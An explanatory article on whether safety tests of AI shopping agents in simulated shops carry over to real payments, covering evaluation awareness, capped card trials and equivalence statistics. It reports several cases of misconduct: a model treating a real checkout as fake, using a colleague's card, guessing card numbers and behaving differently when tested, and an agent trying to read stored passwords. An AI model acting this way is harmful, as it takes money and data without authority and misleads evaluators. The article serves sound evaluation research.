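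Some researchers try to change a model's beliefs through activation steering, which adds a pattern associated with a concept to the model's internal activity while it runs, instead of changing its instructions. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) applied this method to GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Steering the model towards sycophancy, a tendency to please whoever it is talking to, raised its awareness of being evaluated about as much as steering it towards scheming did. A model that acts differently in tests may therefore be trying to give the researcher the expected result, not necessarily to hide anything. If so, a shopping agent might be more cautious when a test is obviously about safety and less cautious when it seems to be about finding bargains.

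### When a model takes a real checkout for a fake one

During its incident, Mythos 5 described a checkout page on the real internet as simulated and filled in a test card number. It had done similar things in training, where the websites were simulated. In one case it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket after reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. In other cases it guessed card numbers or security codes.

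Anthropic estimates that Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation in only about 0.025% of its training runs. But Anthropic also suggests that models may be biased towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because they spend so much of their training in simulated settings. If that's right, a developer shouldn't dismiss misconduct in a mock shop on the grounds that the agent knew the shop was fake, because the agent might wrongly believe the same of a real shop.

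Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that resembled the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. In every run with such an action, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. That belief may have removed a restraint, or the models may have adopted it to justify carrying on. Because the exercise was simulated, it can't show how often the newer models would mistake a real system for a fake one.

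### Telling a model that money is at stake

Other experiments attach consequences to a model's choices without trying to convince it that the whole setting is real. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble worth ten tokens on average. They varied the guaranteed amount to find where each model switched from the gamble to the guaranteed tokens. A more cautious model switches at a lower amount.

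They then told the models what the tokens were for. When the tokens belonged to a person and were worth $10 each, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted a guaranteed amount 0.67 tokens lower than before in place of the gamble. That is $6.70 less on a gamble worth $100 on average. The amount changed by 0.25 tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, barely changed for Claude Opus 5, and didn't change for GPT-5.6.

Opus 5 was more cautious when it was told that the tokens belonged to a person, even with no money mentioned. It switched at 7.98 tokens for a person and 9.10 for itself. Changing "you have a budget" to "you are spending Anna's money" in a test could therefore change an agent's behaviour even if its belief about whether the money is real stays the same.

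The experiment also covered rewards for AI systems, such as extra computing power. Of all 42 comparisons precise enough to use, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. This is some evidence that models would be more careful with money they think matters. But no version told a model that the money was pretend, and Mikaelson and colleagues can't say whether the models took any of the stakes as real. Choosing between two lotteries is also very different from noticing a late shipping charge.

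Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also gave up more for certainty as the sums grew, from about 5% of a gamble's average value when that value was $10 to about 15% when it was $10 million. How an agent handles a $10 purchase may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles a large one, whether or not it thinks the money is real.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) varies its prompts to distinguish a model's response to an offer of money from its acting out how a paid human would respond. The prompts include a promise of payment for each correct answer, a request to behave like a person, both, or neither. A neutral prompt serves as a further control. No model receives any money.

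### How people treat pretend money

Economists have studied a similar problem in people, called hypothetical bias, which is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is their own. List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated how much they valued things by a factor of about three, on average, when the question was hypothetical. Murphy and colleagues (2005) looked at 28 studies that used the same method for real and hypothetical questions, and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts of only 1.35. At that ratio, someone who would really pay $20 for a charger would say $27. A few of the studies had much larger ratios.

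We can't assume from a ratio like this that agents overspend by 35% more in a mock shop than in a real one. People are careful with real money partly because they can't spend it on anything else afterwards, and a model has no such reason. A model may still imitate human caution because it has learned from text about people, but it could do so badly or only in some situations.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) gives good reason to doubt that models accurately imitate how people respond to stakes. In human experiments, raising real stakes usually changes behaviour modestly, and the effect for a given game tends to go in the same direction across studies. When the researchers scaled hypothetical payoffs in cooperation games played by five models, the cooperation rate of one model, Grok, changed by as much as 63.6 percentage points. The models' cooperation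 rates often moved in opposite directions, and much of the change came from making small payoffs even smaller, where a person would hardly notice a difference.

The human studies are more useful for their method. Researchers randomly assign people to make the same choice with real or hypothetical payment, then compare the results. A test of shopping agents can do the same, but it must also check whether the model believed the money was real. Researchers can show people the cash or pay them afterwards. A model has only its input to go on, and Backlund pointed out to Latent Space that people often tell models a simulation is real, so a model could reasonably doubt that claim.

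### What PayBench's framing test could isolate

Plunkett plans to test some of this in PayBench's sandbox phase by comparing an "explicit evaluation" framing with a "realistic deployment" one, according to the plan on Manifund. If the scenarios, models and safeguards stay the same, any difference beyond chance must come from the wording. If an agent's unsafe action rate were 10% when the instructions mentioned an evaluation and 18% when they described an ordinary shopping job, anyone relying on the 10% figure would have good reason to worry.

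The test can't measure the effect of real money, because no payment settles under either framing. It also changes several beliefs at once. A model that reads "this is an evaluation" may conclude that someone is grading it, that the money is fake and that no merchant will suffer. These beliefs could have opposite effects on its behaviour and partly cancel out. A model can also hold one of these beliefs without the others. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, agents made real digital currency payments, so a model could correctly believe that it was being graded and that the money was real.

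A null result would be ambiguous too. The agent might behave the same way with real and pretend money, or it might not have believed the deployment framing. Suppose the agent's unsafe action rate is 10% when it thinks it is in a test and 30% when it thinks the shop is real. If the evaluation wording always works but the deployment wording convinces the agent in only 40% of runs, the measured rates would be:

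- **Evaluation framing:** 10%
- **Deployment framing:** 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%

The test would show a difference of 8 percentage points when the true effect of the belief is 20 points. In principle, Plunkett could recover the full effect by dividing the 8 points by 0.4, but only if the wording affects behaviour solely through the belief and Plunkett can measure how often the agent was convinced.

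Asking an agent whether it believes the money is real may not give reliable answers. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, it said they might in 13% of cases, and in 27% when the question came as a private note. Separate copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions.

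The exact wording is likely to matter too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker that depends on whether it appears to be in an evaluation. Adding a line to the instructions saying that the situation was not an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, probably because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. Both lines worked better than steering the model's internal activity. The marker is an artificial signal, not a mistake with money, but the result suggests that in PayBench, a "realistic deployment" framing that never denies being a test could leave the agent's suspicion mostly intact.

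Plunkett could learn more by separately varying two statements, one about whether the run is an evaluation and one about whether the card holds real money. This would create four versions of each of the 250 sandbox scenarios. Testing three models five times on each version would take another 15,000 runs. The budget is already tight, so Plunkett would probably have to use fewer scenarios.

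## What prepaid cards and strict caps can and cannot show

PayBench would use real payments only in its last phase, with prepaid cards and strict caps, which are spending limits that apply whatever the agent decides.

A trial with a prepaid card and a strict cap would expose the agent to parts of a purchase that a mock card with a fake balance leaves out. But the cap determines which mistakes go through and how much they can cost. If an agent loses only a few dollars in 100 capped purchases, it may be careful, or the cap may have prevented larger losses.

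### What happens when an agent buys the charger

An agent trying to buy the charger from a real shop for $53.98, including shipping, has to reach the checkout before the card matters. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a trial in which the advertising agency Dentsu gave two agents, OpenAI's Dot and Meta's Muse, a credit card around Black Friday 2026. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests to browse its site, and another allowed only three of nearly 150. Visa also reports that shops' older bot and fraud detection often flags a real customer's agent as a threat.

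The shop asks the card's issuer to authorise the payment, through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, a guide to the payment company's card-issuing service, describes the main checks: the account must have enough money, the card must be active, and the payment must be within the owner's spending limits. The issuer can also decline because of a wrong security code or suspected fraud. A mock card that only compares the price with its balance would not decline a payment for either reason. In Dentsu's trial, the bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand before the test could continue.

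An agent may retry a declined payment. Thirty attempts at a mock checkout harm nobody, but card networks charge merchants for excessive retries of a real payment. According to PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties*, Mastercard's fees start after 10 retries in 24 hours or 35 in 30 days, and Visa's after 20 in 30 days. In the US, the fee is between $0.10 and $0.50 per extra attempt. The merchant pays it, so it wouldn't appear on the user's card statement.

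Some payments also require the cardholder to confirm their identity with a second factor, such as a code or a banking app. Stripe's *Testing* notes that European rules require such checks for online payments. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires a face or fingerprint check before each payment, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card*. A trial with these checks measures how often the agent and a person together make a bad purchase. A researcher who approves everything hardly affects the result, but an attentive user might notice the $53.98 and stop the payment.

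Once the issuer approves the payment, it places a hold on the money. If the shop then cancels the order, Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) give the shop 24 hours to send a reversal. Until the hold from a cancelled $45 order ends, a second $45 order on a $60 card would be declined, even though the agent has not overspent. The rules also let a shop that suspects fraud cancel an approved online order within 72 hours, so an agent could report a successful purchase even though the order never arrives.

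The money moves at settlement, usually one or two days later, and the total can change. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives an example of a shop that gets approval for $75 and then collects $92. Mastercard requires the two amounts to match if the shop has marked the authorisation as final, but shops can also request approval for an estimate. Spending limits don't apply at settlement, and shops can always collect on an approved payment, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*. Stripe's description of transaction records also explains that the shop's bank can sometimes collect money without an authorisation.

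If the agent returns the charger, the refund may be hard to match to the purchase. Stripe sometimes links a refund to the wrong payment or to none. Mastercard also exempts non-reloadable prepaid cards from its requirement that issuers handle refund authorisations. A mistake could therefore be harder to reverse on a disposable test card than on an ordinary card.

A subscription may start charging its full price weeks after the agent has finished. In one of Plunkett's scenarios on Manifund, a $1 trial of a PDF tool becomes a $39 monthly subscription. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns that people who don't cancel a free trial in time will probably have to pay. Letting the card expire may not help, since Stripe allows recurring charges on expired cards until the owner cancels the card. But real sellers face some constraints that an invented one may not. In 2020, Visa changed its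 disclosure rules for trial subscriptions so that customers could recognise and cancel them more easily. A mock shop that completely hides the renewal price could make agents look worse than they would at a shop that follows those rules.

A sandbox can imitate many of these steps. Stripe's test cards simulate declines, fraud blocks, disputes, refunds and identity checks without moving money. Because the tester chooses which outcome each card produces, the sandbox can show how an agent responds to a decline, but measuring how often declines happen requires live purchases.

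### Small trials with real money

Dentsu's agents placed 22 orders for a total of $1,845.64, or about $84 each. They bought toys, running gear and kitchen appliances, with price caps of $80 for toys and $150 for shoes and appliances. Anthropic's Claude wrote the instructions and monitored progress. Dentsu gave Dot a B+ and Muse a B−, but each grade combines price, choice and execution, so users can't infer from it how often either agent would break a spending rule.

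*I Gave My AI Agent $25* describes a much smaller trial, in which Jozefiak loaded a virtual debit card and asked an agent to buy a useful gift from Polish online shops. The agent chose a fidget slider but had not managed to buy it after five hours. One shop blocked its browser and another required a login. At a third, the agent got past the bot checks only after switching to an ordinary Safari browser, and then couldn't read the payment form, which came from a different website.

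That agent lost no money, but when the login page stopped it, it tried to read the passwords stored on Jozefiak's computer. The computer's encryption prevented this, not the $25 limit. Unless Jozefiak had given permission, a test of privacy and authorisation should count that attempt as a serious failure. A spending cap limits how much money an agent can lose, but not the other damage it can do with access to a computer.

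Companies have also run demonstrations under closer supervision. TechRadar's *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it* describes a UK trial by Lloyds Bank and the payments company TrueLayer in which an agent paid for nine pizzas directly from a bank account. The customer had approved the order, and the account had limits per payment and per month. Lupa.cz's *Nakupování umělou inteligencí si v Česku otestovaly Mastercard a ČSOB* describes a Czech pilot by Mastercard and the bank ČSOB in which an agent bought a coffee tasting with an ordinary card, also with the user's authorisation. These trials show that the payment technology works, but one approved purchase gives almost no evidence of how often an unsupervised agent makes mistakes.

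Anthropic's Project Deal involved many more transactions. Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss* reports that agents representing 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, made 186 deals in an internal marketplace. On average, participants rated their deals four out of seven. One participant ended up with the same snowboard they already owned. No spending limit would detect that mistake, because the payment was within budget, so researchers have to ask the owner whether the purchase made sense.

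### How the cap changes the result

In each pair of rows below, the agent makes the same mistake, but the payment record depends on the card.

| Agent's mistake | Limit on the card | What the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to pay $53.98 for a charger that should cost under $50 | $50 balance | Nothing |
| | $60 balance | $53.98, which is $3.98 over the user's limit |
| Splits a $130 order into two of $65 to avoid asking for approval above $100 | $100 per payment | $130 |
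| | $100 in total | $65 |
| Starts a $1 trial that renews at $39 a month | $5 balance | $1 |
| | $50 balance | $1, then $39 for the first renewal |

If researchers counted only completed payments, replacing a $60 card with a $50 one would remove the charger mistake from the results without making the agent any more careful. The $5 card is worse for testing subscriptions because it covers the $1 trial but declines the $39 renewal, so the agent appears to have spent only $1. A user with an ordinary credit card would keep paying $39 a month until somebody noticed.

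Spending can also exceed a cap. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, it may take up to 30 seconds to add a payment to the running total, so an agent that placed two $65 orders quickly enough could get both past a $100 daily limit. Tips and fees added later can push the total over the limit too. Researchers who promise a volunteer that an agent can't lose more than $100 should therefore set the limit somewhat lower or agree to cover the excess.

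The type of card can change the outcome too. Tolan's *Why was my card declined?* says the AI companion app rejects all prepaid cards because they don't reliably support recurring payments. An agent that carelessly tried to subscribe with one would be declined, so it would look as if it had avoided the mistake. Mastercard has codes that identify non-reloadable prepaid cards and single-use virtual cards when a payment fails, and other sellers may use them to treat these cards differently. Repeating some purchases with an ordinary card that has a low limit would help separate the effect of the cap from the effect of the prepaid card.

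Researchers should therefore count attempts as well as completed payments. The issuer's records are a good start, because an authorisation request normally includes the shop and the amount. But some declines leave no record at Stripe, and a free trial may begin with a $0 check that Stripe doesn't show the card's owner by default. Researchers therefore also need a log of the agent's actions, including every click on a payment button, and of the final price on the page. If the agent tries to buy the $53.98 charger six times in one run, they should count one failed run and record the five retries separately.

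A capped live run should be compared with simulated runs that had the same hard limits in the payment tool. Suppose an agent tries to overspend in 10% of purchases, both in simulation and in real shops, and the cards in the live trial decline four out of five of those attempts. The agent would then overspend in only 2% of live purchases. Compared with the 10% from simulated runs without hard limits, this would suggest that the simulation exaggerated the risk fivefold, even though the agent behaved the same way in both settings.

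However, a cap that the agent doesn't know about can't affect its choices until the card declines a payment. So the agent's first payment attempt in each run can be compared with a simulated run without limits, if everything else is the same. After a decline, the agent may look for a cheaper charger, ask the user or keep retrying. That behaviour can be compared only with runs in which a hard limit could have stopped the agent.

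Caps can also inflate failure rates. If a user authorises a $200 router and the test card holds $60, the purchase fails even though the agent did everything right. Counting this as a false refusal would blame the agent for the card's limit. Researchers can avoid the problem by recording whether the agent, the shop, the bank or the cap stopped the purchase.

### What 100 purchases can establish

If an agent makes 100 real purchases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. This assumes that the purchases are independent and that each has the same failure probability p. The chance of no failures is then (1 − p)^100, which drops to 5% when p is about 3%.

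For n purchases without a failure, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three:

| Purchases, none of which fail | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 22 | 12.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if every order had been perfect, a trial the size of Dentsu's could establish little, as the first row shows. A run of 100 successes doesn't mean that the agent never fails, because an agent that fails in 1% of purchases would complete 100 without a failure about 37% of the time. If one of the 100 purchases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7%.

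The 100 purchases also have to be independent. Suppose researchers make five purchases at each of 20 shops, and the agent always fails or always succeeds at a given shop. The trial then has only 20 independent results, which raises the upper bound to about 14%. Real agents will usually be less consistent than that, so the bound would fall between 3% and 14%.

The choice of purchases matters even more. Most ordinary orders contain no trap, such as a late shipping charge or a hidden subscription, so an agent can complete them without having to decide whether to stop. If only five of the 100 purchases contain one, passing all five leaves an upper bound of about 45% on the failure rate in such cases. A company could truthfully report having made 100 purchases without a mistake while knowing very little about whether its agent notices hidden costs.

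Testing more purchases gets expensive. Placing 300 orders at Dentsu's average of $84 would cost about $25,000 before refunds, compared with a total funding goal of $35,000 for PayBench. Buying $10 items instead would cut the bill to $3,000, but the trial would show less about the purchases that could hurt a user most.

### Rare mistakes that cost a lot

Suppose an agent loses $40 in 1.9% of purchases and $5,000 in 0.1%. Its average loss per purchase is:

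0.019 × $40 + 0.001 × $5,000 = $0.76 + $5.00 = $5.76

Now give the agent a card with a $50 cap, and suppose that each large mistake empties the card:

0.019 × $40 + 0.001 × $50 = $0.76 + $0.05 = $0.81

The agent fails in 2% of purchases with or without the cap, but the cap makes its average loss look seven times smaller. If the card declined the $5,000 charge outright, the average loss would be $0.76. Someone who used the capped trial to budget for mistakes would miss most of the expected loss, because about 87% of it comes from one purchase in a thousand.

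Removing the cap would do little to fix this in a small trial, because there is a 90% chance that 100 purchases would include no $5,000 mistake. Researchers would need about 3,000 purchases for a 95% chance of seeing one. Recording the full amount of every declined attempt is a cheaper improvement, since the record would show that an agent tried to spend $5,000 even if a $50 card declined the payment. But the tasks have to include some expensive choices, because an agent asked to buy a $20 charger has few opportunities to spend $5,000.

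An agent can commit its user to a large expense before any card is charged. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes how Sebastian Heyneman, a start-up founder, asked an agent to find a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got one for $30,000, which Heyneman couldn't afford. A card limit might have stopped the payment, but an agent can also agree to a fee by email and leave its user with the invoice.

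Small amounts may also affect how carefully the agent behaves. If agents become more cautious as the sums grow, as some models did in the lottery questions, a trial with $10 purchases would overstate how often they make mistakes with $1,000 ones. But expensive purchases often have more complicated terms, such as deposits and cancellation fees, which could raise the failure rate. How price affects failure rates in real purchases is unknown, and a capped trial can't settle it because it leaves out large purchases.

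Plunkett plans to report high-stakes and low-stakes failures separately, so that a few wasted dollars don't get averaged with a serious mistake. The live phase could test some high-stakes cases cheaply, such as giving a shop unnecessary personal data, which may cost nothing at the checkout, or buying a non-refundable ticket, which can cost $10. Researchers would still have to rely mainly on simulation for mistakes that are serious because they are expensive.

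Data from ordinary users may have the same gap. Researchers quoted in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) argue that people sensibly give agents only low-risk tasks when nobody limits users' losses. Their proposed remedy includes underwriting, in which a third party charges a premium and repays the user if the agent fails. An underwriter would need to know how often agents cause large losses, but cautious users and $50 cards would produce little data on this.

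### Consent, shop rules and mistaken payments

Researchers can agree to risk their own money in a live trial, but the shop staff who pack the orders, answer the agent's messages and process returns have not agreed to take part. Buying 300 items and returning them all would be cheap for the researchers partly because the shops would bear much of the cost. It would be fairer to keep or donate most of the goods and to avoid tasks that waste staff time, such as prolonged haggling.

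Volunteers who lend an agent their own accounts need to know what it can read and do, as well as how much it can spend. Jozefiak's trial shows why a promise about the card balance isn't enough. Invented customer details would protect people's privacy but might cause payments to fail. Stripe's fraud checks, for example, compare the address and postcode entered with the cardholder's.

A shop's terms may forbid automated buying even if its software lets the agent in. Researchers should check the terms and ask for permission before a large trial. They shouldn't disguise an agent as a human to get past a block, because doing so carries legal risk and changes the result. Jozefiak's agent, for example, got further after switching browsers. Walmart has built a gateway for agents, with separate profiles that distinguish their purchases from people's. Using only shops that welcome agents is safer,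 but it probably underestimates how often agents get blocked.

The law on mistaken purchases is less settled than the law on stolen cards. *The Next AI Frontier*, an article by lawyers at the US firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that federal rules typically limit a customer's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, if the customer gives adequate notice. But a customer who hands an agent a card has authorised it to buy something. A central question in a dispute would be whether the agent stayed within that authority, and courts have not yet applied the usual legal principles about agents to autonomous AI systems.

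A customer who told an agent to spend less than $50 seems to have a reasonable argument against a $53.98 charge. The argument is weaker if the agent buys a charger that meets every stated condition but doesn't fit the customer's phone. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that several large banks warn customers that they may have to pay when an agent they authorised misunderstands them. Some issuers may be more generous. American Express has announced that it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by specified agents' errors.

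Researchers running a trial should normally pay for their agent's mistakes. Reporting a purchase as unauthorised after deliberately giving the agent a card would be misleading, and a successful claim could pass the loss to an innocent shop. They can reasonably dispute a charge when the shop makes the mistake, for example by collecting $92 after getting approval for $75. They should record both the original loss and any money recovered, because a refund doesn't undo the agent's error.

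### Testing hostile pages with real payments

Researchers shouldn't use real scam sites to test how an agent handles hostile pages, such as PayBench's product page with planted instructions to add a warranty. A scammer could steal the card details or personal data, and any payment would fund the scam. Planting a hostile listing on a public marketplace would be no better, since other people's agents might read it and buy the warranty.

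Researchers can reduce the risk by building their own shop, connecting it to real payment processing and admitting only the test agents. They can then control the hostile text, refund every payment and shut the shop down if something goes wrong. The agents would still face real authorisation and settlement, but the seller would be artificial.

Stripe's agreement prohibits testing its live system with real payment details, according to the company's testing guide, and its general terms ban deceptive activity. A page designed to trick an agent could break both rules even if the researchers own the shop, the agent and the card. Mastercard generally bars purchase authorisations for $1 or other token amounts that don't represent an actual purchase. Researchers would therefore need a written agreement with a payment processor and should sell real goods at ordinary prices.

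If no processor agrees, researchers could test hostile pages in a sandbox and use real money only at honest shops. They couldn't test hostile pages with real payments, but they could still measure how often live checkouts change the total or decline the card.

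## How to design a test that could confirm or refute transfer

Suppose an agent fails in 10% of simulated purchases and 20% of purchases from a live shop. The shop's pages, its staff, the payment system or chance could explain the gap, and a test that changes everything at once can't separate these causes. A better test would keep the scenarios, models, instructions and safeguards the same across the mock environment, the sandbox and a live shop, and change one part of the setting at each step.

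### Changing one thing at a time

Moving from a simulated shop to an ordinary live one makes the pages, people and payments real all at once, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the failure rate. Many merchants keep a staging site, a private copy of their shop for trying out changes, and a cooperating merchant could let researchers use its copy as the sandbox.

| Stage | Pages | Who answers the agent | Payment |
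|---|---|---|---|
| Mock environment | Invented | A language model | Fake balance |
| Sandbox | The merchant's staging site | A language model | Fake balance |
| Sandbox with people | The merchant's staging site | The merchant's staff | Fake balance |
| Live shop | The same pages on the public site | The merchant's staff | Capped card |

If the unsafe action rate were 10%, 12%, 19% and 20% at the four stages, the staff would account for seven of the ten extra percentage points. A developer would then know to improve the simulated seller before spending more on realistic pages.

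The instructions should describe the card the same way at every stage. If they mention real money only in the live shop, the last step changes the wording as well as the payment. The simplest solution is not to mention whether the money is real.

Staff may check orders more carefully once money is at stake, and the protocol can't separate that effect from the effect of payment itself. The merchant has also agreed to allow agents, so the live stage can't measure how often other shops block them. A further round at ordinary shops could measure that, but it would change several things at once.

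Other differences can arise by accident. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how the world responds, and how its performance is scored. These categories make a useful checklist for finding such differences. For example, an agent that pays through a special tool in the mock shop but has to click through a form in the live one has different actions available, even if the pages look the same. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in the physical world, adds that the budgets must match too. An agent allowed 30 steps in the sandbox shouldn't get 100 in the live shop.

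The measured failure rate can depend on when researchers check the outcome. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a smart-home simulator with real lights. The simulator passed all 240 trials. In the real home, the software reported the wrong state in 20 trials (8%) and a camera caught the light in the wrong state in 42 (18%), but every light was right once it had settled (0% failures). A purchase has similar stages: the confirmation page, the card authorisation, settlement and delivery. Researchers have to choose one stage and use it throughout, or report each separately.

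The same experiment shows how PayBench's transfer check, which compares two simulations, could miss failures in live shops. When Zhan and colleagues added a second simulator, it agreed with the first on every case both could judge. Yet the camera had recorded real failures that both simulators missed in 21 of 120 such cases.

Each purchase in the live stage should be made twice, on different days. As with the copied shops, comparing the live runs with each other would show how much of any mismatch between simulated and live results comes from chance rather than from the simulation.

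Live shops also change between runs. If the merchant cuts its shipping charge, the charger's $53.98 total may fall below $50, turning the trap into its harmless lookalike. The scoring software should work out the right answer from the prices shown during each run. Running the stages in random order over the same few weeks would keep such changes from affecting only one stage.

### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

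Researchers who see the real results first can nearly always find some sense in which the simulation "predicted" them. If the absolute rate is wrong, the ranking of models may be right, and if the ranking is wrong, the kinds of failure may match. Before the first real purchase, they should publish:

- the predicted live failure rate for each model and safeguard
- the largest error they would tolerate
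- the result that would refute transfer, and the result that would leave the question open
- the rule for runs with missing evidence, such as a lost log or an order that never arrived
- a simple forecast that the simulation has to beat

The choice of simple forecast used as a baseline can determine whether a test appears to succeed. Zhan and colleagues fixed their predictions of which simulated passes would fail in reality before testing them. The predictions beat a crude baseline in all eleven test sessions, but in the second round, a table of how long each device usually takes to respond beat the predictions in seven of eight sessions. Anyone who chose the baseline after seeing these results could have reported either success or failure.

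Registering forecasts before seeing the outcomes can let readers see what changed later, when, and in whose favour, though it doesn't prevent mistakes. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI registered forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour before its release, then improved their method and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The new forecasts beat those from a set of deliberately difficult prompts on eight of nine types of misbehaviour. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in how they had calculated the competing forecasts, and correcting it reduced the result to six of nine.

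### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Suppose researchers run 50 scenarios once in simulation and once in a live shop. The agent fails ten times in simulation (20%) and 13 times in the live shop (26%). Eight scenarios fail in both settings, five only in the live shop and two only in simulation. A standard test on the seven disagreements gives a p-value of about 0.45, which is far from significant, but this does not show that the failure rates are the same.

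It would be a mistake to treat a non-significant difference between simulated and real failure rates as confirmation of transfer. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that no important difference exists or that the sample is too small to detect one. A badly designed trial with five purchases would almost always find no significant difference, and would therefore count as confirming transfer.

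An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is too large and asks whether the data can rule that out. The usual version has three steps:

1. Choose the largest gap that would not matter, such as 5 percentage points in either direction.
2. Test whether the data rule out a live rate at least 5 points above the simulated one.
3. Test whether they also rule out a live rate at least 5 points below it.

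If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the rates are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

The table applies a 5-point tolerance to several possible results, assuming that simulated and live runs disagree in 14% of pairs.

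| Live minus simulated failure rate | Pairs | 90% interval (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 points | 50 | −3 to +15 | Undetermined |
| +1 point | 400 | −2 to +4 | Transfer confirmed |
| +2 points | 2,000 | +0.6 to +3.4 | Transfer confirmed, with a small real gap |
| +5 points | 400 | +2 to +8 | A real gap, but perhaps a tolerable one |
| +12 points | 400 | +9 to +15 | Transfer refuted |

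The test refutes transfer only if the whole interval for the gap lies outside the tolerance, as in the last row. A statistically significant gap alone is not enough. With more data, the 50-pair trial could confirm or refute transfer.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives a formula for the sample size. For an 80% chance of confirming transfer when the true gap is zero, the number of pairs needed is about 8.6 times the share of pairs that disagree, divided by the square of the tolerance. If 14% of pairs disagree, a tolerance of 5 percentage points requires about 480 pairs, and a tolerance of 10 points requires about 120. If each live purchase cost $84, the average for Dentsu's orders, 480 purchases would cost around $40,000.

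The tolerance should depend on the decision the test will inform. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better guide use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That rule would work poorly here because 50 pairs would give a tolerance of about 15 points, which reflects the sample size rather than how much error a user can accept when deciding whether to hand over a card. Some users may also need to test only whether the simulation makes an agent look better than it is, since one that makes it look worse won't cost them money.

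For rare failures, the tolerance should be a ratio instead of a number of percentage points. Drug regulators already use a ratio. As Tomek and colleagues describe, a generic drug counts as equivalent if the 90% interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. That range is too strict for shopping agents. Even a tolerance of a factor of two would require about 18 live failures, or around 900 purchases at a 2% failure rate, if the simulated rate were already known exactly.

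### Correcting a large simulation with a few real purchases

A simulation that fails the equivalence test can still be useful if researchers measure its error and correct for it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. For shopping agents, the predictions are simulated runs and the measurements are real purchases.

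Suppose the agent fails in 18% of 250 simulated scenarios. The 50 pairs described above are separate scenarios, and in those the simulated rate was 6 points too low. The method adds the 6 points back:

corrected rate = 18% + (26% − 20%) = 24%

The 95% margin of error has two parts, one for the pairs and one for the large simulation:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of paired differences / 50 + variance of simulated outcomes / 250)

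A paired difference is 1 if the agent failed only in reality, −1 if it failed only in simulation, and 0 if the outcomes matched. With seven disagreements in 50 pairs, the variance of the paired differences is 7/50 − (3/50)² = 0.136. The variance of the simulated outcomes is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.136/50 + 0.148/250), or about 11 percentage points.

The 50 real purchases alone would give an estimate of 26% with a margin of about 12 points. The 250 simulated runs therefore improved the precision about as much as eight more real purchases would have. Millions more simulated runs would reduce the margin only to about 10 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

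The benefit of adding the simulation depends on how often the paired outcomes agree. With nine disagreements instead of seven, adding it would make the margin slightly wider than ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by giving the simulated results a weight between zero, which ignores them, and one, which gives the original method. The next table keeps the 20% and 26% failure rates and changes only the number of disagreements.

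| Pairs that disagree, out of 50 | Margin at full weight | Margin at the best weight | Margin from real purchases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 points | 8 points | 12 points |
| 7 | 11 points | 10 points | 12 points |
| 15 | 16 points | 12 points | 12 points |

Researchers should choose the weight in advance, perhaps using a pilot study. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the corrected estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. Tuning the weight on the same 50 pairs makes the margins look a little better than they are.

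A simulation can closely match the average failure rate on live shops and still save few live runs. Savadikar and colleagues found nearly identical failure rates on live shops and the copies described earlier, but the outcomes differed in 26.8% of matched runs. At full weight, even unlimited simulated runs would therefore make the margin of error about 16% wider than using live runs alone. At the best weight, they would save roughly one live run in nine.

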